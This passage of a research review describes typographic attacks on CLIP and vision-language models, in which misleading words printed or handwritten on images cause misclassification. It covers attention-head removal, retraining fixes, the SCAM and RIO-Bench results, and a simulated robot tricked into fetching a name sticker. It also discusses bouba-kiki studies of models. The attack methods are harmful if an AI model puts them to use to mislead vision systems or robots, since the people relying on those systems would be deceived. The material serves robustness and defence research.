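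They also switched off 20 random sets of heads for each model, all of the same size and in the same layers. The average effect on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. So the benefit depends on which heads are off. Dyslexify rejects heads that harm clean accuracy, but neither of the group's methods does. The small clean losses with their methods are therefore stronger evidence that writing and objects reach the class token partly through different heads.

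The heads seem to respond to the look of writing whether or not it spells anything. When the researchers replaced the added words with scrambled letters, the text score ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. In ViT-B, even blank or solid borders gave a partly useful ranking, so some of the heads that seem to read may just attend to the edges of pictures.

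The similarity method can fail because it relies on CLIP's own embeddings. When the pictures used for scoring contained only five different words, the method could no longer predict which heads mattered in ViT-H. CLIP gives similar embeddings to unrelated pictures that contain the same word, so the pictures for a lettering feature looked like a coherent group. The method worked again when the researchers measured similarity with DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

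### Generative models

Removing heads helps much less in models that generate text. Liu and colleagues tested seven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text. These models often have no class token and pass the image patches to a language model, so the researchers set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, although the researchers describe the gains as substantial. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from 48.2 to 49.8 percent.

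Part of that gain may not depend on which heads are switched off. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, switching off random heads in Gemma 3 12B worked about as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, accuracy was 46.9 percent with the selected heads off and 46.0 percent with random heads off. Switching off heads had almost no effect in InternVL3.5.

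Hufe and colleagues had warned that their repair might not work in such models, because the patches also contain information about the text. A patch with letters on it contains that information without an attention head moving it there, so a language model that receives the patch can probably read the word directly.

### Repairs by retraining

An earlier repair changes the weights of the network instead of removing parts of it. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, trained CLIP further on pictures with wrong names printed on them. Because such training can damage a model's other abilities, they then mixed the old and new weights:

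θ = (1 − α) θ(original) + α θ(retrained)

If α is 0.35, a weight that training changed from 0.20 to 0.40 becomes 0.27. The researchers chose α by testing the mixed model on both the new task and an old one. Accuracy on photographs of real typographic attacks rose by 41 percentage points, even though the training pictures had only computer-printed text.

Azuma and Matsui got a smaller gain when they tried this method on one of CLIP's smaller transformers. On photographs of tagged objects, mixing the weights raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, less than half as much as their prefix did. On pictures with printed names, it raised accuracy by 15.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the prefix.

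The prefix also had mixed results against Dyslexify, which removes heads. When Hufe and colleagues compared the two on ViT-L, Dyslexify scored 71.0 percent on Azuma and Matsui's tagged objects and the prefix scored 62.2 percent. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, the prefix scored 82.8 percent and Dyslexify scored 60.6 percent. The reading heads are therefore not always the best place to correct the error, even though they help cause it.

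### Do the reading heads explain the multimodal neurons?

Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron in a ResNet, but the reading heads are in vision transformers. The methods for tracing information through a transformer don't work on most of a ResNet. As Bu and Gandelsman explain, a ResNet applies a non-linear function after each block adds its output, so the image embedding is not a sum of contributions from all the layers. Only the final attention layer can be broken down this way, into contributions from each pair of a neuron and a head.

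The order of processing also differs. In a ResNet, the multimodal neurons come before the only attention layer, so no attention head can cause the Spider-Man neuron to respond to both the written word "spider" and the animal. In a transformer, the reading heads bring information about the word to the class token, and the MLP neurons in later layers can process it further.

The reading heads thus explain how a word gets into a transformer's image embedding, but not why CLIP represents the word and the thing it names in partly similar ways. Their output must differ from word to word, or a label reading "iPod" could not make CLIP choose "iPod" over the other wrong answers. The scores used to find these heads don't show whether that output represents the word's spelling or its meaning.

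A ResNet's final attention layer might also have separate heads for text and objects. Bu and Gandelsman kept ImageNet accuracy within about five percentage points of the original using only a fifth of the neuron-head pairs, but they did not test typographic attacks. A natural next experiment would be to switch off the pairs that respond most to writing.

### Reading in the human brain

People who can read also have a partly separate route for recognizing written words. It includes the visual word form area, which lies on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, near regions that respond to faces and objects. This area comes to respond to written words as a person learns to read. Signals from it and from object recognition come together in the brain's networks for language and meaning, so the word "apple" and the sight of an apple can bring the same fruit to mind.

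Damage to this area or its connections can destroy reading and leave most other abilities intact, a condition called pure alexia. In 1892, the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could no longer read after a stroke, even words he had just written. He could still speak, write and recognise objects. CLIP's partly separate route for written words is therefore no sign that its concepts are organised in a nonhuman way.

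CLIP without its reading heads is more like Dejerine's patient than like a reader who ignores a misleading label. It makes fewer mistakes because it reads less well, whereas a literate person can read "iPod" and still see that the object is an apple. Switching the heads off only when they are unusually active doesn't remove this difference, because it suppresses reading just when there is text to read.

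## Do these models match made-up words to shapes as people do?

A written label such as "iPod" can mislead CLIP partly because the word has a meaning. Made-up words like "bouba" and "kiki" have no meaning, yet most people match "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. This bouba-kiki effect is the best-known case of sound symbolism, a regular link between a word's sound and a meaning or shape. Researchers have tested CLIP and related models for the effect and found conflicting results.

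### The effect in people

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler first described the effect in 1929. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, quote the usual figure of 95 percent agreement, from a task where people see both shapes and assign both names. That task probably exaggerates the effect, because the two words differ in one obvious way and so do the two shapes. In one experiment, agreement fell from 80 to 60 percent when the shapes appeared one after the other.

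*The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems* (Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest cross-cultural test. In it, 917 speakers of 25 languages heard recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" and chose a round or a spiky shape after each word. Participants counted as showing the effect only if they chose the round shape for "bouba" and the spiky shape for "kiki", which would happen 25 percent of the time if they guessed independently. The estimated average across languages was 72 percent (95 percent credible interval 56 to 82 percent). The raw figures ranged from 100 percent for Swedish speakers to 36 percent for Romanian speakers, and were also below half for speakers of Mandarin Chinese and Turkish.

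Cultures can also differ in which features of a shape matter. In *When "Bouba" equals "Kiki"*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016) varied the number, depth and sharpness of the bumps around a circle. Increasing any of these made people in the United States and Taiwan more likely to choose "kiki", but the Americans gave more weight to depth and the Taiwanese to sharpness. In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States were slightly better at recognising newly learned words when the sound fitted the picture, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations.

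Most of Ćwiek and colleagues' participants knew the Roman alphabet, so people who cannot read are an important comparison. Non-literate speakers of Himba in Namibia showed the effect, but speakers of Syuba in Nepal and Hunjara in Papua New Guinea did not, perhaps because the test words contain sounds or sound combinations that their languages lack. One study found the effect in people blind from an early age, who felt the shapes with their hands, though earlier studies had not. Results for children who cannot yet read are also mixed, but researchers have reported the effect in infants as young as four months. Imai (2016) describes brain recordings in which 11-month-olds responded to a mismatched word and shape as if someone had given the shape the wrong name.

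### Rival explanations

One explanation is acoustic. The voice continues throughout "bouba", with most of its energy at low frequencies, whereas the consonants in "kiki" interrupt the voice with abrupt, high-frequency bursts. Another explanation is that speakers round their lips for the "ou" in "bouba" and move their tongues sharply for "kiki". In *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma*, Fort and Schwartz (2022) instead trace the effect to physical properties of round and spiky objects. If so, people could learn the link from what they see and hear.

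The shapes of the letters are a fourth possible explanation, since "k" and "i" look more angular than "b", "o", "u" and "a". Ćwiek and colleagues cite an experiment in which English speakers rated how well made-up words fitted shapes. Only the angularity of the letters affected the ratings when people read the words, but both the sounds and the letters did when people heard them, presumably because literate people think of a word's spelling even when they hear it.

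Ćwiek and colleagues tested this explanation by asking other people to match the written forms of the two words to the shapes by appearance alone. These people made the expected match 76 percent of the time for Cyrillic but only 45 percent for Thai. How well a script's written forms matched the shapes did not reliably predict how often its users showed the effect with spoken words, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a sizeable influence. Speakers of languages written in Roman scripts showed the effect somewhat more often than other speakers, at 75 percent compared with 63 percent. Letter shape cannot explain the results for infants or non-literate adults, but it may strengthen the effect in readers.

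### Evidence for the effect in CLIP

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, reported strong evidence for the effect in OpenCLIP and in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text and uses OpenCLIP's text encoder. They built 324 "sharp" pseudowords, such as "kitaki", from the letters p, t, k, s, h, x, e, i and a, and 324 "round" ones, such as "bodubo", from b, d, g, m, n, l, o, u and a.

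They also chose ten adjectives for sharpness, such as "spiky" and "jagged", and ten for roundness, such as "plump" and "curved". They added up the embeddings of each set and subtracted one total from the other:

w = Σ(sharp adjectives) − Σ(round adjectives)

A pseudoword's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and w, so a high score means the pseudoword lies towards the sharp end. For OpenCLIP, they embedded the pseudowords with the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 pictures from each pseudoword and averaged the pictures' embeddings.

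A randomly chosen sharp pseudoword scored higher than a randomly chosen round one 77 percent of the time in OpenCLIP and 74 percent in Stable Diffusion. The researchers also reversed the test. They used the pseudowords to define a direction and scored the adjectives along it, which separated the sharp adjectives from the round ones almost perfectly. When they scored about 5,500 English nouns this way with Stable Diffusion, the nouns at the round end included "butterball" and "yolk", and those at the sharp end included "shard" and "origami".

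The pictures themselves differed less clearly. A corner-detection program found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures generated from sharp pseudowords and 11.47 in those from round ones. People shown a pair of pictures correctly matched them to "kiki" and "bouba" 73 percent of the time. With other pairs of pseudowords, they were right only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The success rates were 89 and 78 percent in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and questions, but the raw figures are easier to interpret.

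The result for "kiki" and "bouba" also depended on the prompt. In OpenCLIP, "kiki" ranked 67 percentile points sharper than "bouba" with one wording and 35 points rounder with another. The result for the full set of pseudowords varied much less between prompts.

### Do the pictures matter?

The OpenCLIP test compared text only with other text, so it did not show that the model matches pseudowords to pictures. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tested four encoders trained only on text. The two larger ones separated the pseudowords about as well as OpenCLIP did.

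In *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, Iida and Funakura (2024) repeated the test with Japanese versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The table shows the probability that each model ranks a sharp word above a round one, so 50 percent means the model does not distinguish them.

| Model | Pseudowords | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 77% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion | 74% | 97% |
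| Two larger text-only encoders | 76% and 74% | 82% and 71% |
| Two smaller text-only encoders | 53% and 50% | 57% and 54% |
| Japanese CLIP | 43% | 69% |
| Japanese Stable Diffusion | 51% | 37% |

In Ćwiek and colleagues' experiment, Japanese people matched "bouba" to the round shape 89 percent of the time and "kiki" to the spiky one 95 percent of the time, so a weak effect in people does not explain the Japanese models' failure. Iida and Funakura suggest that the models had learned associations specific to Japanese vocabulary. The models placed "p" towards the round end, and it appears in Japanese words such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puyo-puyo" (fat). They placed "g" towards the sharp end, and it appears in "giza-giza" (serrated) and "gotsu-gotsu" (rugged).

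The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they also found a technical problem. The totals for the round and sharp adjectives had a cosine similarity of 0.93 in the English study and 0.98 in the Japanese one. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, the length of their difference is

√(2 − 2c)

This gives 0.37 for the English adjectives and 0.20 for the Japanese ones. Because the Japanese difference is only about half as large, the direction based on it may have captured the contrast between round and sharp poorly.

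### Tests with drawn shapes

Verhoef and colleagues used a task closer to the human experiments. They gave models 17 pairs of drawings, each with a curved and a jagged version, and measured how well made-up syllables fitted each drawing. Syllables like "loo" should fit the curved drawings, and syllables like "kee" the jagged ones.

CLIP and GPT-4o showed the effect when the researchers considered only the best syllable for each drawing. The odds that CLIP's choice contained m, n or l were about six times as high for curved shapes as for jagged ones, but with so few drawings the true ratio could be anywhere from almost 1 to nearly 50. The effect disappeared when the researchers analysed CLIP's probabilities for all the syllables. When GPT-4o could combine two syllables, it answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 13 times for curved shapes and 12 for jagged ones. Two other models, BLIP-2 and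 ViLT, did not show the effect in any test.

The same group then studied CLIP more thoroughly in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025). They tested two versions of CLIP, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten prompts and several sets of words, including Alper and Averbuch-Elor's pseudowords. A pair of drawings counted as correct only if CLIP chose a suitable word for both. Both models succeeded about 80 percent of the time with real adjectives such as "spiky" and "round", but mostly performed at chance with made-up words.

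In a second experiment, the researchers placed the two shapes side by side in one image and used Grad-CAM to find which shape contributed more to the match with a word. Neither model reliably beat chance on "bouba" and "kiki" or on "maluma" and "takete". This result is weak evidence about the ResNet, because its heatmaps highlighted the round shape more even when the word was an adjective for sharpness. The vision transformer did distinguish the shapes when given real adjectives, so its failure with made-up words is better evidence that it doesn't match them to shapes as people do.

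### Why the studies disagree

The choice of pseudowords cannot be the main reason, since Alper and Averbuch-Elor's own pseudowords failed in the 2025 test. The models may be part of the reason, as Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a large OpenCLIP model whose text encoder alone has 340 million parameters, while the CLIP model in the 2024 study has 151 million in total. The methods also measure different things, because a text encoder can place "kitaki" near "spiky" without placing it near a drawing of a spiky shape.

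The strict scoring in the 2025 test could also hide a weak effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that CLIP tended to choose the same few words whatever the drawing. Suppose that it gives these similarities, which are invented:

| Shape | "bouba" | "kiki" |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Spiky | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If CLIP has to choose a word for each shape, it answers "bouba" both times and fails. If it has to choose a shape for each word, as Ćwiek and colleagues' participants did, it picks the round shape for "bouba" and the spiky one for "kiki", and passes. A fairer measure cancels any general preference for a word or a shape:

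D = [s(round, bouba) − s(round, kiki)] − [s(spiky, bouba) − s(spiky, kiki)]

Here s is the similarity, and D is 0.04 − 0.02, or 0.02. A positive D means the model matches the words to the shapes as people do. Verhoef and colleagues tested for much the same pattern in CLIP and found no significant effect. However, they used probabilities, in which a few favoured words can hide small changes in the others, so analysing the raw similarities would be more sensitive.

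### Models that receive speech

CLIP doesn't take sound as input, but some newer models accept recordings. *Measuring Sound Symbolism in Audio-Visual Models* (2024) reports a humanlike link between sounds and shapes in models that process both audio and images. Kouwenhoven and colleagues object that the study used Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method, which may detect associations between words and meanings rather than between sounds and shapes.

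In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 2,930 made-up words as text, phonetic symbols or synthetic speech. The models had to choose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round", and the researchers derived the expected answers from human ratings of speech sounds. The models' average performance was above the baseline for 13 of 19 pairs of opposites, including sharp and round. But the models often did well on different pairs than people did.

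In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate how round and how pointed 536 made-up words sounded in recordings of a human speaker. Qwen3-Omni's ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.47. The ceiling, estimated by comparing the ratings of two halves of the human group, was 0.84. The strongest acoustic predictor of people's ratings was spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. None of the models relied on it to a similar degree.

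Gemini 3.5 Flash nevertheless matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the right shapes every time. Its ratings of the 536 less familiar words correlated at only 0.39 with people's. When asked in English whether each famous word sounded round or pointed, with no shapes shown, it called both round every time. Tsai and colleagues suggest that Gemini recognised the famous words and used what it had learned about them. The other three models that could take the matching test did much worse, and one always chose whichever shape came first. Yet all four rated the shapes alone almost exactly as people did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so they could tell which shapes were round.

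### What could produce the effect in CLIP?

Since CLIP never hears speech, it can only learn the effect from text and images. Text about the experiment itself probably doesn't explain Alper and Averbuch-Elor's results, especially those for hundreds of new words. When the two researchers searched about two billion captions from OpenCLIP's training collection, they found only 12 that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba". Stable Diffusion also produced nothing relevant when they asked it for pictures of the experiment.

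Real vocabulary is a more likely source. Ćwiek and colleagues cite evidence that English names for round things, such as "ball" and "balloon", contain more rounded vowels and more consonants made with the lips than names for spiky things. A model could learn these patterns from spelling and apply them to new words. Some made-up words also resemble real ones. For example, Stable Diffusion's picture for "donudo" resembled a doughnut.

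Letter shape may help explain how CLIP matches made-up words to shapes, even though its text encoder receives number codes for pieces of words and not images of letters such as the angular "k". CLIP can match even nonsense strings to pictures of their letters, so its text embedding of "kiki" may contain some information about how the word looks in print. None of these studies tested that possibility.

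A positive result would thus show that CLIP associates certain spellings with roundness or sharpness, but not that it does so for the same reason that an infant who can't read matches made-up words to shapes. The association might not even depend on a link between text and images, since two text-only encoders also did well. A negative result would not show that CLIP can't connect words with pictures. More than a quarter of the people in Ćwiek and colleagues' experiment did not match both words as expected, yet they could presumably connect ordinary words with pictures, and CLIP matched real adjectives to the drawings fairly well. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that current models lack humanlike mappings between the senses, but testing a model without hearing can't show whether it would link sounds to shapes.

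Each possible source predicts a different pattern of results:

| Source | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Text about the experiment | The effect appears for "bouba" and "kiki" but not for new words |
| Similar real words | It weakens for made-up words that resemble no names for round or spiky things, and varies with the training language |
| Letter shape | It appears when the image encoder receives the words as pictures, and changes with the font or capital letters |
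| Sound | It requires a model that receives speech, and follows cues such as spectral tilt |

Researchers could use capital letters to test whether the look of a word matters, because "MALUMA" looks more angular than "maluma" but sounds the same. To test whether images matter, they could train one text encoder on captions alone and another on the same captions with their images. If only the second linked new made-up words to sharpness or roundness, the link would have to come from the images.

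## Do newer vision-language models still fail this way?

GPT-4o did not reliably match made-up words to shapes, but it seldom misidentified objects because of a misleading real word. In the largest test with photographs of labelled objects, it chose the object over the written word 96.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.1 percent for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. Some other generative models in the same test did little better than guessing.

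### The SCAM photographs

Westerhoff and colleagues made this test, called SCAM, because earlier photo collections of real objects with written labels had little variety. Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, for example, pair 20 objects with only eight words. SCAM has 1,162 photographs, with 660 object labels and 206 written words. Nine people took them with nine different phones, in places such as homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock.

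The researchers also made two edited copies of each photograph, one with the word covered in the note's colour and one with the same word put back in a computer font. All three versions show the note, so any difference in the results comes from the writing rather than from the note hiding part of the scene.

Each of 99 contrastive encoders chose between the object's name and the written word. Twelve generative models chose between the same two options, listed in varying order after the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" Guessing would give 50 percent, so a score well below that means the model chose the written word more often than the object's name.

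| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50x4 | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-bigG-14 | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
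| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Handwritten words lowered the encoders' accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and printed words by 36. RN50x4, the network with the Spider-Man neuron, chose the written word for two-thirds of the photographs. GPT-4o got roughly 37 of the 1,162 photographs wrong, compared with six when the words were covered. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 103 wrong, compared with eight. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models at the bottom of the table from 2025, so newer models are not necessarily harder to mislead.

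The two-option question could make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it lists the word on the note as a possible answer, and a model can match the two letter by letter. It could also make them look better, because it rules out every other mistake.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed words are a good substitute for handwriting in such tests, but print is the stronger attack on encoders. Among encoders that scored above 90 percent with the word covered, handwriting misled the average encoder on 31 percent of the photographs and print on 43 percent. Almost every photograph that misled an encoder in handwriting also did so in print. For the generative models, the two were about equally effective overall but often worked on different photographs. Only 62 percent of the photographs that misled the average model in handwriting also did so in print.

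### Why some encoders resist better

OpenAI's encoders did worse than almost all the others. To see how much the training data matters, the researchers compared versions of one architecture, ViT-B-16, that the OpenCLIP team had trained on different datasets. Accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 68 to 92 percent. In the table below, CommonPool is a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, and DataComp is a selection from it. The middle column shows how many pairs each model processed in training, counting repeats, and is taken from the models' names.

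| Training data | Pairs processed | Accuracy with a handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that overlap with ImageNet's categories | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp, smaller version | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 68.4% |

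Among the four models that processed a billion pairs, which make the fairest comparison, filtering the data with OpenAI's CLIP lowered accuracy by almost 18 points compared with no filtering, as one would expect if that filter favours captions that repeat the writing in the image. But the full range of 23 points also reflects the amount of training. The larger version of DataComp produced a more vulnerable model than the smaller one, possibly because longer training improves a model's ability to read.

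Some encoders probably resist the note because they can't read it. In the appendix, Westerhoff and colleagues list a smaller model, ViT-B-32, that processed only 128 million pairs from CommonPool. It identified 88.1 percent of the objects with the word covered and 89.8 percent with the word visible. Park and colleagues' CLIP models began to read only after processing about 200 million examples. A good score on SCAM therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish an object from a written word.

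Models with smaller image patches were less accurate. When trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B scored 74.7 percent with 32-pixel patches and 69.2 percent with 16-pixel patches. OpenAI's versions of the two models scored 60.8 and 39.7 percent. Smaller patches may make handwriting easier to read, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP's base model rose from 81.4 to 85.7 percent when it received larger images, which also spread each letter over more patches.

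Encoder size had no noticeable effect, but larger notes misled encoders more often. Among models trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8 percent and CLIP models 69.0 percent, though that comparison involves only two models of each type. SigLIP's lead over OpenAI's CLIP is much larger, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in training data.

### The language model's part

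The LLaVA models in the test all use the same OpenAI encoder, a version of ViT-L-14 for larger images. By itself, this encoder chose the object for 33.9 percent of the photographs. LLaVA 1.6 reached 58.4 percent with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9 percent with a 34-billion-parameter one, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify most of the objects, even though its final embedding usually lies closer to the written word.

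Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. LLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version uses a language model from a different family, and its 13-billion version did no better than its 7-billion one. Gemma 3 scored 58.1 percent with 4 billion parameters, 52.0 with 12 billion and 81.7 with 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0 percent with 90 billion. Still, the largest model in each of the LLaVA and Gemma families was by far the most robust, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of 47 models also found less interference in larger ones.

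The LLaVA model most robust to typographic attacks was also the most accurate at reading text. It scored 69.3 percent on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, compared with 63.8 percent for a version with 7 billion parameters. Its robustness therefore doesn't come from reading poorly, unlike that of CLIP with its reading heads removed.

Westerhoff and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA 1.5 more robust by training it with a different encoder of nearly the same architecture. By itself, the new encoder loses only 25 points on SCAM, compared with 65 for the original, but the LLaVA model trained with it did worse than the one with the original encoder.

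| Encoder in LLaVA 1.5 | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 97.2% | 54.7% |
| The more robust replacement | 89.7% | 45.5% |

Writing lowered the two versions' accuracy by about the same amount, 42 and 44 points. This may be because the encoder's score on SCAM depends on its final embedding, whereas LLaVA receives the vectors for the separate image patches, which may contain the word in either encoder. The lower accuracy with the word covered also suggests that the replacement did not work well with this training procedure, which the researchers had not adjusted for the new encoder. They tried only one language model, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from better encoders.

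Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. Cheng and colleagues had been more successful when they told LLaVA what to look at instead of just warning it.

### Reading when asked and ignoring when not

A model could get a perfect score on SCAM by ignoring all text. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) object that such tests reward the wrong ability, since a self-driving car has to both recognise pedestrians and read road signs. Their test, RIO-Bench, therefore includes two questions about each of 3,166 photographs. One asks which of four objects is present, and the other asks about writing already in the scene, such as the brand name on a computer.

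The researchers also added misleading text to copies of the photographs. For the object question, they printed one of the three wrong options. For the reading question, they had a language model write a plausible wrong answer and printed it away from the real text, so that a careful reader could still answer correctly.

| Model | Objects | Objects, misleading text | Reading | Reading, misleading text |
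|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |

Qwen3-VL, the newest of these models, lost 24 points on the object questions. LLaVA 1.5 is two years older and reads text far less accurately, but the added text misled it slightly less. Models of this size have become better at reading text without becoming better at recognizing when to ignore it.

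A printed word misled the models more when it was close in meaning to the right answer. Qwen3-VL scored 76.8 percent when the word came from a distant category and 66.2 percent when it came from a neighbouring one, and the other models showed the same pattern. The four answer options stayed the same, so harder options can't explain the difference. Related words also interfere slightly more with people's naming, although Lemesle and colleagues found no such effect in CLIP. In these models, a related option may already be a stronger rival to the right answer, so the word needs to add less to change the model's choice. SCAM uses only unrelated words and may therefore make models look more robust than they are.

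Waseda and colleagues also tried Cheng and colleagues' prompt. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the object questions with misleading text from 65.9 to 76.1 percent but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 72.4 to 64.0. Both models did worse on the reading questions, by 12 to 13 points, because the prompt directs attention away from text.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained each model on 16,000 examples with misleading text. One version used only object questions, and the other used an equal mix of object and reading questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL.

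| Training | Objects, misleading text | Reading | Reading, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Object questions only | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Both kinds of question | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training on object questions alone taught the model to neglect writing in general, while training on both kinds of question preserved its ability to read. The researchers describe the second result as learning to decide when to read. But the added word was always a wrong answer to the object question, so the model could also have learned to reject whichever option was printed on the picture. There is some evidence for this in the results with the most closely related words, where the model trained on both kinds of question scored 99.4 percent, compared with 98.1 percent on pictures without misleading text. The word seems to have helped by ruling out the most plausible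 wrong option. Printing the correct name on some of the test pictures, as Stanislav Fort did with CLIP, would show whether the model had learned this shortcut.

The researchers then trained only part of each model. For Qwen2.5-VL, training the language model alone raised accuracy on the object questions with misleading text from 65.9 to 98.5 percent, whereas training the encoder alone lowered it to 62.3. Training the encoder may have had little effect of any kind, since it left the model's other three scores unchanged. But the gain from training the language model alone shows that the original encoder already supplied the necessary information.

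Unlike CLIP's image encoder, the one described in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) takes a written instruction along with the picture. When the researchers printed the name of one ImageNet category on a picture of another, the instruction determined whether the embedding represented the picture or the word. Telling the encoder to ignore text made it more robust.

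### Which writing misleads a generative model

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, altered the misleading text in 600 images, 200 of them from SCAM, to find out which properties of the text cause the errors. They tested two generative models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, whose accuracy averaged 88.9 percent without the text and 57.1 percent with it. Accuracy rose to 64.6 percent when they changed only the text's appearance, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, and to 86.6 percent when they changed or removed its meaning.

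Some of that second gain is trivial, because the changes included deleting the text. But they also included replacing "pen" with the vaguer word "object" and words with meaningless characters. The average score across these changes was so close to the score without text that the meaningless characters can't have done much harm. Nonsense text hurt CLIP more in Materzyńska and colleagues' test, though that test also had a thousand possible labels.

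In a larger experiment with 1,810 images, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they matched the picture. When the words were relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if they matched the picture than if they didn't. When the words were irrelevant, matching the picture made little difference. Writing thus affects these models mainly when it could help answer the question. People show a milder form of this effect, since a printed word interferes more with naming a picture if the word is one of the answers used in the task.

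The researchers used this result to build a defence that needs no access to a model's internals. It finds text that might affect the answer and replaces it with a different irrelevant word in each of two copies of the image. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original one. On SCAM and two similar collections, the method corrected between 67.9 and 75.0 percent of the errors that misleading text had caused in four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It changed about 1 percent or less of the correct answers to wrong ones.

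### A robot that fetches the label

*Not What You Asked For* studies a robot that relies on CLIP to find things. In a simulated home, the robot had to find an object, such as a cup, and carry it to another place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface where the robot would come across it before the real object.

Without a sticker, the robot completed only ten of the 1,199 simulated tasks, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Only these 59 tasks could be used to test the sticker's effect. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, and in 37 of those it took the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of a sticker, because the sticker was visible in the background when CLIP classified the knife.

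The robot used CLIP to compare each thing it detected with the name of the object it was looking for, and accepted a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.28. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the right object between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker bearing the object's name scored about as high as the object, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and still accept the object. This attack is easier than the one on the apple because the sticker only had to match the name the robot was looking for, while the word "iPod" had to outweigh the appearance of a fruit.

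A single error could also have a lasting effect, because the robot kept a map of the home marked with what it had identified. In several tasks it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back to collect it.

The researchers had added CLIP to the robot. The original robot identifies objects with a different program, which they say does not respond to written words. They made the change because other robots rely on CLIP, and they had also misled one of these, EmbCLIP, in a navigation task. The result shows how far an error can spread when CLIP provides the final identification of an object, but not how often household robots in use would make the mistake.

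### The newest models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether a misleading label makes the GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 models misname an object. The newest models with published results of this kind seem to be Qwen3-VL, from autumn 2025, and, among the leading closed models, Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

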